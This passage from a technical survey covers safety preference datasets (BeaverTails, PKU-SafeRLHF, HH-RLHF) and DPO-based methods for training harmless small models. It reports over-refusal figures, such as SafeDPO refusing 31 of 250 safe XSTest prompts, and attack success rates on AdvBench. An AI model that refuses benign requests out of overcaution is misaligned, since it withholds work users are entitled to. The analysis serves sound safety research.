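For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues collected 265,000 labelled pairs from 44,600 prompts. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. For each of 19 categories of harm, the team gave a model definitions, examples and safety guidelines to violate, then asked for three questions of increasing severity. A model also expanded prompts by adding a reason for asking. Generating prompts by category let the team control the mix of topics, whereas BeaverTails inherited its mix from existing collections.

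The answers come from three Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, one from each of the first three generations, all fine-tuned on the same Alpaca instructions. After a model had written one answer, the team sampled ten candidates for the second, kept the three least similar to the first, and discarded garbled ones. The dataset has 32% less garbled or unclear text than BeaverTails. Choosing dissimilar answers should also suit DPO, because in the simplified model Fisch and colleagues studied, preferred responses lost probability faster when the two answers were similar.

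Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels. Minor harm needs no outside help. Moderate harm is often illegal and requires the authorities or professionals to intervene, while severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. About 72.5% of the unsafe pairs are moderate, 14% severe and 13.5% minor. The standard DPO loss ignores these levels, so a pair about an insult counts as much as one about a terrorist attack.

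The labels reflect both human and GPT-4 judgment. GPT-4 first labelled each answer and explained its reasoning, then 28 annotators made their own decisions with GPT-4's assessment on the screen. GPT-4 also did the first quality check on finished batches. Annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3% of items and with the researchers on 83.8%, while GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 86.2%.

Ji and colleagues say the joint procedure improved consistency, and it may have improved accuracy too. These figures cannot show whether it did, because the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestion and may have deferred to it when unsure. The figures are also not comparable with the 81.68% for BeaverTails, which measures agreement between crowdworkers.

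### HH-RLHF and the less bad answer

HH-RLHF is the public release of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022. About 73% of it concerns helpfulness, and about 42,000 pairs of conversations concern harmlessness. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer in each of these pairs without a definition of harm, and they did not record whether either answer was acceptable.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part |
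|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Existing red-team collections | Mostly language models | Crowdworkers in live conversations |
| Source of answers | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models, 7–8 billion parameters | Anthropic's research models |
| Comparisons | 361,903 | 166,800 | About 42,000 |
| Safety label for each answer | Yes | Yes, with severity | No |
| Categories of harm | 14 | 19 | None |
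| Form | One question, one answer | One question, one answer | Often several turns |

The missing safety label is a serious problem. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random tenth of the preferred conversations, about 4,200. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it failed, for example by repeating the question, misunderstanding it or producing nonsense. In the remaining 43.7%, the preferred answer was itself harmful, and the annotator chose it because the alternative was worse.

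The authors did this reading themselves, and another team might draw the line between a failed answer and an acceptable one differently. Even a more lenient line would leave a large share of the preferred answers harmful. SFT on the preferred answers, the usual step before DPO, would teach a model to imitate the harmful ones, and DPO would then train it to favour them over the rejected answers.

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF also contain such pairs. If the labels of the two answers were unrelated, about 31% of BeaverTails comparisons would be between two unsafe answers. The real share is probably higher because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. In one example from PKU-SafeRLHF, both answers explain how to break into a government database and are labelled "severe harm", but one is marked as the more harmless. Users can find and remove such pairs by their safety labels in these two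 datasets, but not in HH-RLHF.

### Searching for wrong labels

Re-labelling hundreds of thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues used an algorithm to search for errors. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assumed that conversations with similar numbers have the same true label. They used the pattern of agreement between the labels of similar conversations to estimate how often annotators had mislabelled safe and unsafe items. They then flagged the labels that differed most from those of similar conversations.

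The algorithm flagged 6.96% of the labels in BeaverTails, 4.46% in the 2023 PKU-SafeRLHF and 15.11% in Anthropic's harmlessness data. One BeaverTails answer was labelled "unsafe" although it only told the user that there was no legal way to hack Amazon for free books. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a list of insults for French people was labelled "safe".

These percentages count suspicious labels, not confirmed errors, since people did not check them all. The estimated error rates are higher. In BeaverTails, about 15% of truly safe pairs had the label "unsafe" and 11% of truly unsafe pairs had the label "safe". That puts accuracy between 85% and 89%, within the range that worker agreement suggests. The rates also indicate that annotators were somewhat more likely to mislabel a safe pair than an unsafe one.

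To test Anthropic's data, the team split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, although both might be harmful. They estimated that the resulting labels were no better than chance. When they analysed whole pairs instead, the algorithm flagged only 5.4% of them. Anthropic's annotators had been asked which answer was worse, and they mostly answered that question. That comparison is misleading if it is read as a judgement that the other answer is safe.

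This type of algorithm is particularly weak on safety data, because a refusal and a set of instructions responding to the same question share the question and many of its words. They may well be neighbours even though they should have opposite labels, so the algorithm will probably flag some correct labels and will miss some errors.

The practical gain from cleaning BeaverTails was also modest. On test items where the original and corrected labels agreed, training on the cleaned data improved a small classifier from 91.6% to 92.1%. A generative model trained with DPO may react differently, but the result suggests that the scattered errors in BeaverTails matter less than the choice of which comparisons to use.

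### Requests and answers that are missing

Correct labels would not help with situations the datasets don't cover. The most obvious gap is harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. BeaverTails takes its prompts from red-team collections, and the PKU-SafeRLHF team required model-written prompts to violate a safety guideline. Both datasets still contain a few harmless questions. The BeaverTails guidelines explain, for instance, that a list of four-letter slang words is safe. But neither dataset has a systematic set of such questions with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal.

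HH-RLHF has many ordinary requests in its helpfulness part, but they cover different subjects from the prompts in its harmlessness part. Chehbouni and colleagues found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness part, and piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmlessness part. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part, and "American", "old" and "young" in the helpfulness part. A model could learn from these differences to associate certain groups with danger instead of attending to what the user wants.

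Both Peking University datasets lack long conversations, since each record has one question and one answer. They therefore have no examples of a user who begins innocently and works towards a harmful request over ten turns. HH-RLHF includes longer exchanges, but in most of its pairs the two conversations differ only in the last answer. A model trained on these pairs with DPO can learn how to respond at that point, but not how an earlier answer might have prevented the problem.

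The datasets also contain few disguised requests. Prompts that average 13.6 words have little room for a fictional frame or a false professional identity. PKU-SafeRLHF has longer prompts, but the added text usually supplies a motive without hiding the aim. In one of the team's examples, a user complains about the cost of treating industrial wastewater and then asks how to discharge it into a river unnoticed.

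The datasets cover specialist dangers thinly because annotators can only judge what they understand. The guidelines for PKU-SafeRLHF classify questions that require expert knowledge of programming, finance or physics as unmarkable, and annotators could withdraw them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that legal, medical and financial uses need further labels from experts. An annotator without specialist knowledge may not be able to tell working instructions from useless ones when the harm depends on a technical detail.

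All three datasets also predate the use of small models as agents that run programs, read files or send messages. Their records contain text answers but no tool calls or results of actions. In the Peking University datasets, the answers are at most 512 tokens long. An annotator could mark an answer that explains how to delete someone's files as unsafe, but the datasets contain no pair in which one model deletes the files and the other asks first.

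Even for plain questions, the answers come from old models. The newest model that contributed to PKU-SafeRLHF was built on Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and all the answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B. None come from Qwen3, Gemma or OLMo 3, so a current model trains on responses it did not write, whereas DPO assumes that it wrote them. A current model is also less likely than the older ones to produce garbled text and more likely to give a fluent, detailed answer that is wrong or dangerous.

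### Whose judgement the labels express

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 70 crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of preferences in BeaverTails. They planned to recruit more widely on international platforms. PKU-SafeRLHF had a smaller team of 28, and its paper describes the dataset as focused on English, with limited coverage of other languages and of regional differences in what people find offensive.

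Some of the rules are open to dispute. The BeaverTails guidelines classify encouraging users to join demonstrations under violence and crime. PKU-SafeRLHF rates an organised but unauthorised protest of medium size as moderate harm, the same level as hacking a small company's servers. Many people would consider advice on organising a peaceful protest harmless or even valuable. A developer who trains on these labels adopts these rules along with the less controversial ones about poisons and theft.

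In BeaverTails, a factual error makes an answer unsafe only if the error concerns law, morality or personal safety. For example, its guidelines class an answer as safe even though it describes the events of 6 January 2021 as a presidential election in Ukraine. The harmless ratio of a model trained on such labels is therefore a poor measure of whether its answers are correct.

The datasets cover harms unevenly. BeaverTails has few examples of child abuse and animal abuse compared with violence, as Ji and colleagues note, and its categories overlap. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues generated prompts category by category, which gave them more control over the balance, but they still list some categories as underrepresented. PKU-SafeRLHF also has no separate category for self-harm or child abuse among its 19, so anyone checking for either must search broader ones such as psychological harm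 and sexual content.

### From labels to a trained model

Dataset records can reveal errors in the training signal before anyone trains a model, and can help predict how much damage those errors will do. Random mistakes by workers weaken the signal, but it still favours the safer answer if most labels on a pair do. If most workers share a mistake, the signal favours the wrong answer, and more labels of the same kind will not correct it.

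A dataset's records are a much poorer guide to how a model will behave on inputs unlike those in the data. A model fine-tuned only on short English questions may or may not refuse harmful requests in French or late in a long conversation. It might, because the same weights produce all its answers and its pre-training covered far more text.

Connecting a feature of the data to a behaviour requires training on different versions of the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They found that training on HH-RLHF can make models over-refuse more for some demographic groups than for others. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that they could more easily attribute the behaviour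 to the dataset. Current chat models have usually learned to refuse before DPO begins, so the same experiment would be harder to interpret with them.

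## Experiments that change which answer is preferred

Each pair of answers in PKU-SafeRLHF comes with four judgements: which answer is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether each one is safe. The DPO loss uses only one judgement, which answer is preferred, so whoever prepares the data must reduce the four to one. Training on the helpfulness ranking pushes a model towards giving detailed instructions for crimes. Training on the harmlessness ranking avoids this but does little to reward usefulness, and when both answers are harmful, it still pushes the model towards one of them.

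### SafeDPO's rule

Kim and colleagues, at LG AI Research, derive their rule from a stricter version of the RLHF objective. The model should still earn a high reward, here for helpfulness, and stay close to the reference model, but every answer it can produce must also be safe:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response y that π can produce

The cost c(x, y) is positive if the answer is unsafe. Earlier methods limited only the average cost, so a model could offset a few dangerous answers with many very safe ones.

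The constraint can be moved into the reward by giving every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. The formula for the best policy from the DPO derivation still applies, and because e to the power of minus infinity is zero, it becomes

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

where Z(x) now sums over safe answers only. Suppose that, when asked how to steal from a shop, the reference model explains a method 90% of the time, declines curtly 6% of the time, and declines but mentions a food bank 4% of the time. If mentioning the food bank earns 0.1 more reward than the curt refusal and β is 0.1, the best policy mentions it 64% of the time, declines curtly 36% of the time and never explains a method.

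This reward also determines which answer should win each comparison. Between two safe answers, the more helpful one tends to win, as in ordinary DPO. A safe answer always beats an unsafe one. Two unsafe answers both have a reward of minus infinity, so the comparison has no meaning, and the best policy would produce neither. The rule follows directly:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, keep the pair as it is.
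- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

Here is the rule applied to three pairs for the shoplifting prompt.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Safety labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and mentions a food bank | Declines curtly | Safe, safe | Keep: the food-bank answer is preferred |
| Explains how to remove a security tag | Declines curtly | Unsafe, safe | Swap: the curt refusal is preferred |
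| Explains how to remove a security tag | Suggests wearing a big coat | Unsafe, unsafe | Drop |

Training then proceeds as in ordinary DPO, without a reward model or a cost model. SafeDPO doesn't use the harmlessness ranking, which is an advantage because annotators agree on that ranking much less often than on safety labels.

### The safety margin Δ

SafeDPO has one extra setting, Δ, which demands a wider gap between a safe answer and an unsafe one. For these pairs the loss becomes

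loss = −log σ(margin − Δ)

Pairs of safe answers keep the ordinary loss. Kim and colleagues used Δ = 10 and β = 0.1 in their main comparison. At the first step, when the margin is zero, a safe–unsafe pair then has a gradient weight of 0.99995, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The difference is larger later in training, because the weight falls to 0.08 when the log-ratios are 25 apart in ordinary DPO, but only when they are 125 apart with Δ = 10. Safe–unsafe pairs therefore continue to change the model long after their effect would have nearly disappeared in ordinary DPO.

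Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the best policy, because that policy already assigns zero probability to unsafe answers. Δ can still change the model that a real training run produces. At Δ = 50 the model became less helpful, which they attribute to a gradient weight that stays close to one. The loss then behaves much like the unweighted method that produced meaningless text in the original DPO experiments. They recommend keeping Δ at 10 or below.

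### What the proof assumes

The proof that SafeDPO solves the constrained problem relies on two main assumptions. The first is that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of at least some fixed δ > 0. Kim and colleagues consider this mild because a refusal is always possible. The second is that rewards lie within a fixed range.

The proof replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty C for unsafe answers and then lets C grow. To keep the total probability of unsafe answers below ε, it is enough that

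C ≥ (highest reward − lowest reward) + β · log((1 − δ)/δ) + β · log((1 − ε)/ε)

If β is 0.1, the reference model answers safely only 1% of the time, and the target is one unsafe answer in a thousand, C needs to exceed the range of rewards by just 1.15. So the optimum is safe even if the reference model is usually unsafe.

Training may not reach that optimum, because the proof equates two averages over all pairs of answers, while the experiments had about 27,000 training pairs. On a safe–unsafe pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so probability taken from the unsafe answer can still go to an answer that no annotator has seen, a problem that Xu and colleagues found in ordinary DPO. The proof also assumes that the safety labels are correct. If both answers are unsafe but an annotator labelled one of them safe, the rule trains the model towards that answer and applies Δ in full.

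### Four ways to choose, one starting model

To compare the choices, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, built on Llama 2, on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a subset with about 30,000 pairs. Starting from this model, they ran DPO on the helpfulness ranking, on the harmlessness ranking, and on the helpfulness ranking without the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe. They also ran SafeDPO from the same model. All four runs used the same β, learning rate and number of epochs.

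GPT-5.1 judged the responses to XSTest, which were used to measure over-refusal on the safe prompts and the harmless ratio on the unsafe ones. Partial refusals counted as refusals. For the dataset's own test prompts, a cost model judged safety and a reward model scored helpfulness, on a scale where the SFT model gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness gets 10.

| Training | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmless ratio, XSTest | Harmless ratio, dataset's test prompts | Helpfulness score |
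|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% | 37.6% | 10.0 |
| DPO on helpfulness, unsafe preferred answers removed | 0.4% | 26.5% | 49.8% | 9.1 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% | 96.9% | 4.6 |

DPO on helpfulness made the model less safe than it had been after SFT, when its harmless ratio on the dataset's test prompts was 45.5%. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, although a sample of that size is compatible with a true unsafe-answer rate of about 1.5%. It refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 10 for DPO on harmlessness. Kim and colleagues report harmless ratios above 95% for SafeDPO on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

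The paper attributes the over-refusal to the hard constraint, which makes the model cautious about any prompt that resembles a dangerous one. The data probably contribute too, because nearly all the training prompts are provocative and a model can fit the safe–unsafe pairs by refusing any prompt that mentions killing or stealing. But DPO on harmlessness used the same prompts and over-refused much less, so the data can't be the whole explanation. The large Δ may also contribute, and running XSTest with Δ = 0 would help test this.

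### Why removing the bad pairs is not enough

Removing every pair with an unsafe preferred answer raised the harmless ratio on XSTest only from 14.5% to 26.5%, even though it eliminated the most obviously wrong training signal.

In every safe–unsafe pair that this filter keeps, the safe answer is also the more helpful one. The model can therefore fit these pairs by learning to be clear and thorough, without learning anything about danger. The filter removes the pairs that would separate safety from helpfulness, where the unsafe answer is more helpful but the safe one should be preferred. SafeDPO keeps these pairs and swaps their labels so that the safe answer is preferred.

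In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues added Δ = 10 to the filtered run, which then differed from SafeDPO only in lacking the swapped pairs and the extra training steps they bring. In a separate evaluation on the dataset's test prompts, this addition raised the run's harmless ratio from 50.5% to 62.1%, while SafeDPO reached 97.2%. The swapped pairs also lowered the helpfulness score from 8.8 to 4.9, presumably because the model stopped answering many of the harmful questions.

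Adding Δ to plain DPO on helpfulness gives a similar result. The extra term works in reverse on pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe and rejected answer is safe. Their gradient weight starts at 0.00005, which practically removes them from training. The harmless ratio rose from 38.6% to 51.6%, about the same as with filtering.

DPO on harmlessness improved much more with Δ, from 76.8% to 93.9%. The harmlessness ranking already puts safe answers above unsafe ones, so it needs no swaps. DPO still trains on pairs in which both answers are unsafe, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

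The helpfulness scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4 gave SafeDPO 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and gave the model trained with DPO on helpfulness 4.3, while the reward model ranked them the other way round. In one example, a user asked for the best scams. GPT-4 scored a list of scams at 1 or 2 for helpfulness, depending on its instructions, and advice to take a side job at 8 to 10. Human raters, who were told to judge helpfulness separately from safety, found SafeDPO's answers much less helpful than the SFT model's. GPT-4's helpfulness score therefore partly measures safety.

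### Other ways to combine the two rankings

SafeDPO never trades safety for helpfulness. Three other methods let a developer trade some, and each adds the second ranking at a different point.

MODPO, the method in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, puts it inside the loss. The developer fits a reward model to the harmlessness ranking and then trains the language model on the helpfulness ranking. If w is the weight on helpfulness and s is the harmlessness score, the loss is

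−log σ(margin / w − ((1 − w)/w) · [s(preferred response) − s(rejected response)])

With equal weights, MODPO gives a pair an initial gradient weight of 0.018 if the preferred response scores 4 points lower on harmlessness than the rejected one, and 0.98 if it scores 4 points higher. MODPO thus reduces the influence of a pair whose helpful answer is dangerous, but it doesn't reverse the preference. In theory, the reversal comes from annotators who rank the same two answers the other way round. Where a pair has only one label, the reversal must come from other pairs.

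The MODPO team trained models on 10,000 BeaverTails examples, using six weightings of helpfulness against harmlessness. When a harmlessness model and a helpfulness model supplied both the labels and the scores, MODPO gave better trade-offs than two simpler methods, one that added two DPO losses and one that averaged the parameters of two separately trained models. With human labels, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judging the answers, MODPO gave a better trade-off than multi-objective RLHF. It took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. These experiments measured harmlessness on red-team prompts, without human judges.

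Wachi, Tran and colleagues, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, run DPO twice instead. Their method, SACPO, rests on a property of the formula for the best policy. If the goal is the reward plus λ times a safety score, the exponential splits into two factors:

π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(λ · s(x, y)/β)

The first two factors on the right describe the best policy for helpfulness alone. So a developer can run DPO on the helpfulness ranking, use the result as the new reference model, and run DPO on the harmlessness ranking with β/λ in place of β. The order of the two steps shouldn't matter, because the factors can be multiplied in any order.

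Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF for safety and helpfulness, one after the other, and found that the two orders usually gave comparable models. With β/λ at 0.01, however, training on safety first gave a clearly different result. They have no definite explanation, but suspect imperfect optimisation or a model that cannot represent the ideal policy. A small β also lets the second step move the model far from where the first left it, so the helpfulness training may have undone some of the safety training.

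To avoid retraining for each value of λ, the researchers also averaged the weights of the helpfulness-only model and a deliberately cautious safety model trained from it. This variant, P-SACPO, outperformed averaging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety. They tested safety on 83 red-team prompts and helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts. They kept the two sets separate because, in early tests, GPT-4 had rated safe models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

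Kim and colleagues included the published SACPO and P-SACPO models in their XSTest comparison. SACPO gave harmless responses to 86% of the unsafe prompts and refused 2.4% of the safe ones. The figures were 84.5% and 1.2% for P-SACPO, and 84.5% and 3.2% for Safe RLHF, the Peking University group's reinforcement learning method. All three refuse far fewer safe prompts than SafeDPO but respond harmfully to about one unsafe prompt in seven. The better choice depends on the use, and a developer who can also filter requests may well prefer a model that refuses fewer safe prompts.

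Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, compute a numerical target for each pair of answers from its helpfulness ranking and two safety labels. Their method, BFPO, minimises the squared distance between this target and the difference in the answers' log-ratios. The difference is always the more helpful answer's log-ratio minus the less helpful answer's. Their settings give these targets:

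| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target for the difference in log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −100 |

Like SafeDPO, BFPO swaps the preferred and rejected answers when only the more helpful one is unsafe. It differs from SafeDPO when both answers are unsafe, training the model towards the less helpful one on the view that vague bad advice does less harm than detailed bad advice. BFPO also uses a squared loss, which stops rewarding a wider gap between the two answers once the gap reaches its target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

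Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and 30,000 helpfulness examples from UltraFeedback, a general dataset with ratings from a language model. The table shows the share of harmless answers to harmful prompts and a helpfulness score from AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests responses to ordinary instructions. IPO, an existing variant of DPO, also uses a squared loss but no safety labels.

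| Training | Harmless answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 96.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 62.9% | 11.0 |
| DPO, both datasets mixed | 39.7% | 14.7 |
| IPO, both datasets mixed | 89.8% | 13.2 |
| BFPO | 95.2% | 13.3 |

Mixing the datasets under plain DPO gave the least safe model. But IPO recovered most of the lost safety with the same mixture and labels, so BFPO's targets can't explain all of its safety gain over DPO. BFPO also draws equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples for each batch. Without either this balancing or the constant that separates the targets for unsafe pairs, its share of harmless answers was 88.8%, about the same as IPO's. Its AlpacaEval score was higher without them, at 15.6. AlpacaEval is a weak test of over-refusal, because its prompts don't resemble harmful ones.

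The targets helped more in a second experiment, which fine-tuned Zephyr, a chat model already trained with DPO, on its own answers instead of another model's. Zephyr answered 9,000 harmful prompts twice each, a classifier labelled the answers, and the team kept about 1,500 prompts that had led to harmful answers. Training on these raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8% with BFPO, but only to 74.4% with DPO and 72.8% with IPO.

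### Who writes the answers

DPO assumes that the reference model wrote both answers. Public datasets violate this assumption, and so does the common practice of taking the preferred answer from a stronger model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these violations affect safety.

One study took six base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and gave each the same kind of SFT, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. It then ran DPO on each model with the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts but with preference pairs from seven sources. In three of these, the rejected answer was the model's own, and the preferred one was the human-chosen answer in the dataset, an answer from GPT-4o, or an answer from a larger open model. In three others, the preferred and rejected answers were those a reward model scored highest and lowest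 in a pool. The seventh source was the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

The table gives attack success rates on 100 AdvBench prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. The last column averages all six models.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
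| Larger open model's answer over the model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |

All six models were safest when trained on pairs in which they had written both answers. In a repeat of the comparison with UltraFeedback prompts, the source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only such tests would miss the difference in safety.

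Wang and colleagues blame a shortcut that the model could take when GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers. A linear classifier could tell these answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. The model could apparently fit the pairs by imitating GPT-4o's style, and the gradient then vanished before the model had learned much about harm. Attack success rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately separable. Pairs that were very hard to separate did less well, perhaps because the two answers differed too little in safety.

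The shortcut remains unidentified. The team removed differences in average length, formatting and relevance from the human-chosen pairs, one at a time. The attack success rate went from 51% to 49% for length, 60% for formatting and 53% for relevance, so none of these was the main cause.

Another, simpler problem with the three worst sources is that nobody checked whether the preferred answer was safer than the model's own. After SFT on safety data, a model often refuses already, and labelling that refusal "rejected" because GPT-4o wrote the other answer would train it to refuse less. The comparison between the three pools is fairer because a reward model chose both answers each time, and there the average advantage of the model's own answers shrinks to between 8 and 14 percentage points.

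Even that advantage depends on how attack success is judged. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked typical refusal phrases. By this measure, the pool of eleven models did as well as or better than the model's own answers on all six models, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54%. The keyword count is crude because a harmless answer may contain none of these phrases. For one Mistral model, it gave a success rate of 89%, compared with 3% when GPT-4o was the judge. But with such a large disagreement, people should read the answers themselves. The experiment also did not test for over-refusal. The safest conclusion is that a stronger model's answers are not automatically good preferred responses.

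Using the model's own answers also reduces the compute and effort that DPO saves. The developer must generate new answers for every model and use a reward model or classifier to evaluate them, instead of downloading finished pairs.

### Weaker rejected answers and close pairs

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for self-generated data, though it concerns other tasks. Cai, Zhu and colleagues held the preferred answers fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. Their students were Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, which had first learned to imitate a stronger teacher. At every size, rejected answers from smaller models used without further training gave better results than the student's own failures. For a 14-billion-parameter student, the score on a programming test rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected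 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from zero to 100%.

The proposed explanation is that a good student model's wrong answers are nearly correct. A program with one wrong boundary condition shares most of its features with the correct program, so lowering its probability gives DPO little useful contrast. Consistent with this, rejected answers worked better when the reference model assigned them lower probability, whichever model had written them.

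Cai and colleagues tested programming and mathematics but not safety. In their data, a program or answer checker had confirmed that every preferred answer was right and every rejected one wrong, and a student model can't pass the final test by copying the teacher's style. Safety data have no such check, so if a large model generates all the refusals and a tiny one all the harmful answers, DPO may train the student to distinguish the two models' outputs, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues describe.

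The same caution applies to pairs whose two answers are of nearly equal quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. The model did worse as the gap got smaller. They then used DPO on the clear pairs, followed by SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, another test of general helpfulness, from 20.4% to 16.6%.

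Pang and colleagues didn't measure safety either, and their method could make a model less safe when used on safety data. Two detailed sets of instructions for the same crime may be a close pair, and SFT on the preferred one would teach the model to write such instructions. A developer trying the method on PKU-SafeRLHF would first have to use the safety labels to remove every close pair whose preferred answer is unsafe.

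## Experiments that change the starting model

Nearly all the experiments so far gave the model some SFT before DPO. Many developers publish both a base and an instruction-tuned version of their small open models, so users can often choose which to start from. Applying DPO directly to the base model would save a training stage, but DPO assumes that the reference model could plausibly have written both answers in each pair. A base model that continues a question with more questions rarely writes anything like those answers.

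### DPO without instruction tuning

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and IBM tested the effect of the starting model in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), which reports more than 300 experiments on four models with 7 billion parameters. Two were base models, LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7B, and the others were instruction-tuned versions of these, Vicuna-v1.3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained each model with SFT or DPO on BeaverTails or HH-RLHF, using five random seeds throughout. Each run took 700 steps of 16 examples, or about 11,000 examples, on one 40 GB GPU.

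For the harmlessness runs on BeaverTails, the team paired two answers to the same prompt, one labelled safe and one labelled unsafe. To measure the effect, they gave each model 1,000 text openings known to draw toxic continuations and had a classifier score what it wrote, with higher scores for less toxic text.

The two Mistral models scored almost the same before training, 1.255 for the base model and 1.273 for the instruction-tuned one. After DPO with QLoRA on the harmless BeaverTails pairs, the base model's score fell to −3.701 and the instruction-tuned model's rose to 3.520. The table shows the scores after this training.

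| Starting model | SFT with QLoRA | DPO with QLoRA | DPO with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 1.863 | −3.701 | 0.641 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.981 | 3.520 | 5.117 |
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 2.008 | 3.364 | 3.204 |
| Vicuna-v1.3 (instruction-tuned) | 2.246 | 4.711 | 5.367 |

DPO uses the language model as its own reward model. As a possible explanation, the team suggests that a base model may be unable to represent the reward, especially for a narrow preference such as harmlessness. They did not test this hypothesis.

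The paper's own results fit this explanation poorly. LLaMA-1 is also a base model, and weaker than Mistral on the paper's knowledge and reasoning tests, yet DPO gave it a better toxicity score than SFT did. With LoRA instead of QLoRA, Mistral's score fell only to 0.641. If harmlessness were the harder preference to represent, training on helpfulness pairs should have done less damage, but it lowered base Mistral's score to −9.375. Some of those pairs prefer an unsafe answer, which might explain a drop, but the same pairs raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's score to 2.170.

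The prompt format is another possible cause. The team wrapped the prompts in the chat templates of Vicuna and Mistral. Vicuna's template is mostly plain English describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a base model can follow. Mistral's uses bracketed markers that probably mean little to a model without instruction tuning. Likelihood displacement could also be involved, if the preferred answers lost probability to toxic text. Logging the probability of the preferred answers and repeating the Mistral run with a plain-text template would help distinguish these explanations.

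Standard ability tests did not detect the collapse. Base Mistral's accuracy stayed at 59.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and rose from 39.5% to 40.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs instead raised the toxicity score to 3.199, but accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 14.9%, and the model's answers beat GPT-4's only 0.5% of the time on AlpacaEval. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many preferred responses in this dataset are harmless only because they fail to answer the prompt, so base Mistral may have learned to do the same.

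The researchers recommend instruction tuning first and DPO second. The evidence supports this advice better than it supports their explanation. On both instruction-tuned models, DPO gave a better toxicity score than SFT with either dataset and either kind of preference. On base models, DPO ranged from clearly better than SFT to far worse, and nothing measured beforehand predicted the outcome. However, the models date from 2023, and toxic continuations are a different problem from helpful answers to dangerous questions.

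### Eight base models with the same preparation

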